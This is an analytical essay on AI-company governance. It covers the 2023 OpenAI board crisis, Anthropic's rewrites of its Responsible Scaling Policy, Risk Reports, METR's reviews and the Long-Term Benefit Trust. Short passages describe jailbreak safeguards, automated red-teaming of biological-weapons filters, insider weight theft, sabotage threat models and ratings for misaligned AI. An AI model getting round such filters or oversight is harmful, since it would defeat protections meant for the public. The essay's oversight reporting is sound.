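By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces a passage in which they said they would leave "imminently" unless every director resigned, two new lead independent directors joined the board, and Altman and Brockman returned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three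 days earlier, also signed. Venture capital investors were meanwhile looking for grounds to sue.

The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would get his board seat back. Bret Taylor would chair a new three-member board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Fortune (2023) reported on 22 November that Altman also had to accept an investigation into his conduct before the dismissal. The staff got most of what they had demanded, but D'Angelo kept his seat.

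### Why the dismissal did not last

The board had the legal right to decide, but by Monday it had little practical control because almost no one would carry out its decision.

A board cannot replace 97% of a research company's staff at once, as it could a few executives who resign in protest. Mass resignations are usually hard to organise because each person fears being one of the few who leave. Microsoft's promise of a job for everyone removed most of that fear. The staff also had money at stake, because investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in doubt. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it would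 go ahead once Altman was back, and the investors completed it in early 2024.

The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes staff who had little desire to work at Microsoft and thought it slow and bureaucratic. On Monday the remaining directors were reportedly prepared to find out who would really leave, but they settled before anyone had to.

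Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable because it could afford to hire them. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that taking on the OpenAI team would have cost about $25 billion, mostly to match pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a figure of up to $29 billion at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Even the lower figure is more than $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but the board could hardly ask it for help surviving a walkout that it was offering to pay for. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. That may well be true, but Microsoft did not need to demand it after offering the staff jobs.

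The directors discussed one alternative that weekend, a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever described the talks under oath in October 2025, in testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He opposed the merger, recalled that Toner was the director who supported it most, and did not know which side had proposed it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

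The board's silence did as much damage as Microsoft's money, and the directors could more easily have avoided it. Nadella asked them for specifics and got none. Shear, their own choice as interim chief executive, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The staff made the same complaint in their letter. Yet the independent directors already had a 52-page memo from Sutskever, who wrote on the first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Publishing it would have exposed her while she was campaigning for Altman's return. This may help explain why the directors kept quiet, though they have not given it as their reason.

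The board's small size made the dismissal possible but also made it easier to reverse. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors left for unrelated reasons, which produced that majority. After Sutskever changed his mind, three directors remained opposed to nearly the whole company, and replacing two of them was enough to end the dispute. A larger board would have been harder to pressure, but it might never have agreed to dismiss Altman.

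### The outside review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary but not the report itself, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. They had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".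 Based on these findings, OpenAI said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board.

The findings do not fully support that confidence. The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal is a weak one, because boards regularly dismiss chief executives they are not obliged to dismiss. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, but the summary does not settle whether Altman had misled the directors. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the settlement that restored him. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he felt too far removed from the investigation to vouch for it.

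### What later testimony added

In video testimony that the jury in Musk's lawsuit saw in May 2026, Toner said the dismissal had no single cause. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati complained that Altman told different people opposite things. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. He blamed the dispute on "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

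The evidence that the board was poorly informed is firmer. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

This makes WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for the dismissal less reassuring. Directors who do not work at the company learn about its safety practices largely from its executives. If they cannot trust the chief executive's account, they cannot oversee safety, even when no particular product worries them.

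But Sutskever's memo was a weak basis for a dismissal. He had relied heavily on Murati and said it had not occurred to him to check her accounts with the other people involved. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of an internal safety review, in connection with the model GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague. By 2025 he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and said the affair had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that no board could accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and falsely claimed that none was needed, but he was assuming that the lawyers would prove those facts.

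### A bad decision or a failed structure?

Criticism from the directors' own side supports the view that the staff were right to overrule the board. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella called it "amateur city", as Courthouse News reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A nonprofit has no shareholders who can vote out its directors, so a staff revolt may be one of the few ways to correct a serious mistake by the board quickly.

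The staff particularly objected to a remark by Toner. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission, she replied, according to Sutskever, that it would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since investors and employees had all agreed that the Charter came before their stakes. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that November was not one of them. It was up to the board to explain why the situation in November was that extreme, and it did not.

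The opposing view is that the structure failed its first test. McCauley had joined the board believing it could resist pressure from investors. When it tried to, investors and staff with shares forced it to back down, and the largest investor then helped to choose the new directors. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes text messages from 21 November in which Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives. Nadella objected to two of them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman is unlikely to have asked the question if Microsoft's answer did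 not matter.

These two views are compatible, because the first is about whether this dismissal was justified and the second is about whether any dismissal would have lasted. A board that had checked its case carefully and explained it openly would probably have kept more of the staff, perhaps enough to survive. But the share sale and Microsoft's interest in keeping the researchers did not depend on how well the directors behaved. A board that delayed a lucrative model because it was dangerous would also be asking employees to give up money while a rich company offered them jobs. So even if the directors handled the dismissal badly, there is reason to doubt that better directors would have prevailed.

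### What changed afterwards

| Date | Members of the nonprofit's board |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Brockman (chair), Altman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |
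| May 2026 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi |

Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo has stayed on the board. The directors who joined in March 2024 had run or advised large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new members lacked their predecessors' safety experience. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. OpenAI later added Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 and also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

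In March 2024 the board also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, set up more committees, including one on mission and strategy, and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline addressed a weakness in how concerns could be raised, since Sutskever had sent his memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board after Altman's return. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the company gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was no longer necessary.

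The board kept its legal power over the chief executive, but none of the reforms announced in March 2024 required it to explain a dismissal publicly or helped it withstand an employee walkout. The financial stakes have grown since then. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and investors valued the company in 2026 at about ten times its valuation in the share sale that Altman's dismissal put in doubt.

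## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause commitment

OpenAI's directors had to decide during a crisis whether to act against their own company. Anthropic tried to settle such questions in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which specified when the company would have to pause, so that nobody would have to win an argument for pausing when the time came. Anthropic kept this rule through three revisions of the policy and removed it in the fourth, in February 2026.

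The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic had in 2023. ASL-3 was stricter and was meant mainly to keep people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If a model became capable enough to need the next level's safeguards before Anthropic had them ready, the company had to pause.

| Version | What Anthropic must do if its safeguards are not ready | Exception for competitors |
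|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | An "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Not train or deploy the model, unless interim measures give the same assurance | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals all have strong safeguards | None needed, because the rule already depends on rivals |
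| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, with a reminder that it may pause in other cases too | None needed |

### The rule from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic presented version 2.0 as a more flexible policy that kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If the required safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic might block a model's answers on a dangerous subject while it finished a better filter. If interim measures were not enough, it would have to withdraw the model. This was a sensible change, since a pause is only a means of preventing harm. Its weakness is that the executives who stand to lose from a pause also decide whether the substitute is good enough.

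The exception for competitors grew at the same time. Version 1.0 had limited it to an extreme emergency. Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer created a serious risk by passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception, still in a footnote, now covered the situation in which Anthropic was most likely to want it, since competitors with weaker safeguards are more common than extreme emergencies.

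Anthropic also gave up fixed tests. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explains that tests written in advance can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. From version 2.0 onwards, it instead had to make a positive case that a model was well below each threshold. This was stricter in one respect, because doubt about a model now counted against the model.

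When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, replaced its autonomy tests without amending the policy, and not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, but it dealt with three of the four by changing the policy. The testing interval went from three months to six, new wording permitted the change to the autonomy tests, and the safety margin became an aspiration. Anthropic had decent reasons for each change. Teams rushing to meet a three-month deadline had little time to improve their tests, and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. One of the two lessons Anthropic drew was that its policies needed more flexibility, and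 it later made them much more flexible.

In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds in version 2.1 and dropped its deadline for defining the tests for each later safety level. It now said the deadline added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is plausible, but this promise is much easier to keep than one to define tests by a certain point. The levels above ASL-3 were still largely undefined in 2026, when Anthropic stopped using them as a basis for future requirements.

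Anthropic released version 2.2 in May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. The new version changed a footnote so that those safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insiders compromised by a state, from stealing a model. Previously, the only insiders excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's restrictions, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of the theft.

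That argument is incomplete, because a single thief who posted a model's weights online would permanently give everyone a copy without safeguards, whereas Anthropic can repair a jailbreak. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it. Anthropic may still have been right that insider theft was a small part of the risk, and it has not dismissed the threat from insiders altogether. For the most advanced systems, it now recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not evade.

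### How version 3.0 works

Version 3.0 centres on a table of four dangerous developments: AI that helps people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, AI with enough access and independence to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer ought to do. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It will argue for the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

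The two lists differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with AI that can automate research make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at around SL4, the second-highest of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan for when it has such AI is a list of projects, such as recording and analysing all its critical AI development work. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but doesn't guarantee how safe its AI would be.

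Anthropic sets dates for these projects in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade its own progress. It may change a goal, though it "will strive to avoid" making one less ambitious merely because it cannot meet it. The only penalty for missing a goal is to Anthropic's reputation, and Williams and Freund cite the company's acknowledgement that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

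Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

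Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated-research threshold) and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their opinion, but they cannot block anything.

An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

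But Anthropic has no duty to delay if it has two close rivals and only one is careful, or if it cannot tell how careful they are. These are the conditions of a close race, which Anthropic expects. In the Alder example, pausing sacrificed little when the rival paused too and much when it did not. Anthropic's promise now covers only the first case.

Some readers took the appendix to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the situations listed there. Anthropic corrected this in version 3.1, and by the time of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it only to considering a pause.

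### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that its old policy had partly worked. Needing to reach ASL-3 had pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic then gave three reasons the same approach would fail at higher levels.

One of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its later experience supports this: it has rewritten its definition of automated research twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the new rule on delay is a strange solution to ambiguity, because it requires more information than the old one did. Anthropic previously had to judge only its own models and safeguards. It now also has to judge its rivals' from outside, and it must delay only if the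 evidence about them is clear or strong. Doubt about competitors therefore removes the duty to delay under version 3.0, whereas doubt was a reason for caution under version 2.0.

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. This is sound reasoning about a race, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen", and version 2.2 of the policy already had an exception for it. Anthropic could have waited until a careless rival appeared, shown that the rival was dangerous, and then lowered its safeguards. Removing the commitment altogether also removed the requirement to show that a rival was dangerous.

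There is a case for ending the pause commitment. Few readers had noticed the exception, so the commitment looked firmer than it was, and Anthropic may have expected to need the exception soon. But it could have addressed this by moving the exception from the footnote to the first paragraph.

The remaining reason was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards required at later levels. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security, which would have to withstand top-priority attacks by the world's most capable hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is good evidence about SL5, but in the new policy Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, even for the most advanced systems and for the industry as a whole. It has not shown that a company of its size cannot achieve SL4. If a safeguard is impossible, a company that promised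 not to build dangerous models without it has a reason to stop building them, which was the purpose of the promise.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for rejecting that option, because a pause commitment with safeguards that any company could satisfy would have misled people more than an open withdrawal. But Anthropic could also have kept the pause as the default and required the board to publish its reasons for each exception.

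### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics of version 3.0 often cite earlier statements by Anthropic's staff, such as the claim that the policy tied the company to the mast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also supports these critics. Its first sentence calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and the exception appears only in a footnote much later.

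Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part commentary on his blog, argues that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on. In his view, this makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments in future. He thinks Anthropic was not going to keep the commitment anyway, and he thanks the company for saying so in advance. He argues that having a good reason to break a promise does not undo the harm of breaking it.

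Karnofsky denies that a substantial pause was ever a core goal of such policies. He considers the whole strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He helped invent these policies, so his account is good evidence of what their inventors hoped for, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic told its recruits and customers because, as Mowshowitz notes, he was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

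Anthropic can also correctly reply that it had always called the policy a living document and that it followed its own procedure for changing it. But a change it was entitled to make could still let down people who had relied on the commitment. The fairest description is that Anthropic promised to pause by default, reserved an exception in a footnote, and then dropped the default. Someone who joined the company or held off from criticising it because of the commitment has a legitimate grievance, even if they had read the footnote.

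Under version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to publish reports on a schedule, to protect staff who report violations, and to delay in the situations the appendix describes. Mowshowitz's description of it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", in the second part of his commentary, is therefore too strong. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can change any of this whenever it likes, so readers must ultimately trust the company.

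An exchange in October 2026 concerned that kind of trust. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of actions that made him ask what sort of company Anthropic was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests aggressively. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices cost the company a great deal, though he suspects that other considerations forced some of them. Amodei's list is a reason to think well of Anthropic's current leaders, but the pause commitment was supposed to hold whether or not people had reason to trust them, and even if others replaced them.

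### Risk Reports and Roadmap goals since February

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 and its second, which ran to 186 pages, on 14 August 2026, just inside the six-month limit. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a blog post on the second report, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though none went above "low". Its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier rating for weapons of known types after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Those filters are part of the ASL-3 protection that Anthropic still promises to maintain whatever its rivals do. The gap is worrying, but the report served its purpose by disclosing it.

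METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the chapter on automated research in both reports, although the policy did not yet require an outside review. In the first report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. METR had access to confidential material and made its criticism public, which is a real achievement for the new system.

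Under version 3.0 of the policy, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the full text of a report. Since July 2026, Anthropic has only had to give it to 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some facts were too sensitive to share so widely. That is reasonable for a company with trade secrets, but the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now check it against the full text.

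Anthropic logs every change to the Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old wording of goals the company has met, changed or dropped.

| Roadmap goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done, with two projects |
| Study how keeping more customer data could improve safety | 1 April 2026 | Done, but Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
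| Plan a highly isolated research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly done, with little work on physical security |
| Publish proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Done, as of 8 July |
| Keep training in line with Claude's published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with parts unfinished |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October |
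| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Open, and extended to data centres |

The clearest success was the search for jailbreaks. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own biological weapons filters and compared the system's results with those of outsiders competing for rewards. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and equalled it once. It took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

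Anthropic did not finish its goal concerning Claude's constitution, the published account of how it wants its model to behave. It had promised to check a sample of its training data against the constitution. The check found nothing that other reviews had missed, and Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal 18 days after the deadline, while it considered which alignment goals would be more useful. Retiring an unfinished goal after its deadline substantially weakens Anthropic's promise to "strive to avoid" doing so, even though dropping a check that finds nothing can be good management. The Roadmap's alignment section now has no dated goal.

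### The automated-research threshold

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared it had met the threshold for automated research. This was a partial test of Karnofsky's argument that a company is more honest about thresholds when crossing one does not force it to pause.

Anthropic had changed the threshold in the meantime. In February, the threshold was a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in how much researchers get done. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times better methods, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compared the actual pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It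 added that AI able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost would also meet the threshold.

On 8 July Anthropic made the test of pace harder to meet. Progress now also had to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had observed before AI contributed much to research. And the trend had to seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, where previously it was enough that it "could". If AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stayed steady, Anthropic did not want to count that as the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic raised the threshold when it was getting close to reaching it.

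In its August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also spent months inside Anthropic measuring the speed of its research. It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

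Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic removed some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it stated in a filing for its stock listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones, and points out that both statements can be true.

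This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, since a company facing a compulsory pause would have had a strong reason to delay the finding that Anthropic announced. It is hard to know how much the absence of a compulsory pause contributed. The announcement came five days after METR published its review, in a document where misleading investors can be illegal. Outside scrutiny and securities law might have led Anthropic to be just as candid under the old policy.

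The declaration also shows what the old rule might have required. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model beyond it without stricter safeguards, which it never fully defined. Since Anthropic did not think that any current model had crossed the new threshold, the old rule might not have required a pause in November 2026, though it would have been close to doing so. Version 3.4 instead has a list of projects, which Anthropic had not yet finished. In the Roadmap, Anthropic had thought automated research plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have met most of its goals by then. Comprehensive monitoring of its AI development was not due until January.

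Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to meet higher safety and security standards. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for developing AI slowly enough to do so safely.

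Anthropic is postponing training because its safeguards are not good enough, which is what a pause commitment would have required. Critics who expected version 3.0 to end such restraint have so far been wrong. The delay also counts against Anthropic's claim that it cannot realistically act alone. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, yet Anthropic accepted the delay. However, the company itself chose the standard and the length of the delay, and it can resume training in January even if nobody outside the company thinks its safeguards are ready.

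### Adaptation or reversal

Interim measures and the move away from fixed tests were adaptations that still served the policy's original purpose of keeping dangerous models behind adequate safeguards. The wider exception for competitors weakened that purpose, and the end of the pause commitment reversed it. Anthropic said in version 3.0 that the old policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, and that the new one does not. Karnofsky understands the purpose differently. Risk Reports and dated goals are useful additions that have encouraged work on safeguards and informed the public, but they do not replace a promise to stop, because Anthropic could have published them and kept the promise.

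Anthropic announced the change openly and published a long explanation the same day, but its formal records are less detailed. The changelog gives the February rewrite two sentences and a link, and Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts, though it did for several smaller revisions. Its website notices have also omitted changes. The notice for version 2.1 mentions the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the deadline that Anthropic dropped. The notice for version 3.1 lists two minor clarifications but omits a third item in the changelog, on internal feedback about Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each report, but by version 3.4 Anthropic only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback".

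The commitment had not yet forced Anthropic to pause when it was removed, but the company could see that keeping it would become harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required only a written case about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic had already begun to publish such reports. The next threshold was dramatic acceleration. Anthropic rewrote the policy while it could still present the change as a matter of principle, and nine months later it announced that it had reached that next threshold.

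Nobody outside the company had the power to prevent any of this, since the board needed only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

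## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock listing

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. The trust has the right to appoint most of the directors who approve the company's safety policy, but it could not veto the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. Commercial pressure grew on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. The trust now shares control of the company with Anthropic's seven co-founders, and public investors got almost none.

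### A stockholder with no interest in profit

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, argues that AI could do great harm to people who never deal with the company and so cannot bargain with it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh those people's interests against profit, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, a stockholder with a duty to the company's mission and no claim on its profits.

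The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, with no economic rights and no vote on ordinary business. Its main power is to elect and remove certain directors. Legally it is a purpose trust, in which the trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic expected the trust to involve itself in extreme events, such as a choice between testing a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market, rather than in everyday commercial decisions.

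The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time and service. Anthropic says they serve one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, "in consultation with the company". Its board chose the first five. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on so few people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

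Those first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. The others were Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Only Shah was still a trustee in July 2026, when the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). Bernanke joined Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, leaving one of the five places empty.

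Anthropic says these four have experience in global health, national security, law, policy and economics. That list omits AI safety, which the company names first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's prospectus, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Someone who ran a central bank through a financial crisis may well resist pressure better than a researcher would. But the trustees will have to rely on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous, and most of the people who know are Anthropic's employees.

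### Appointing the board

Anthropic gave the trust power over the board in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The trust was to elect a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic chose this staged approach because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult. It also gave its newer investors a board seat of their own.

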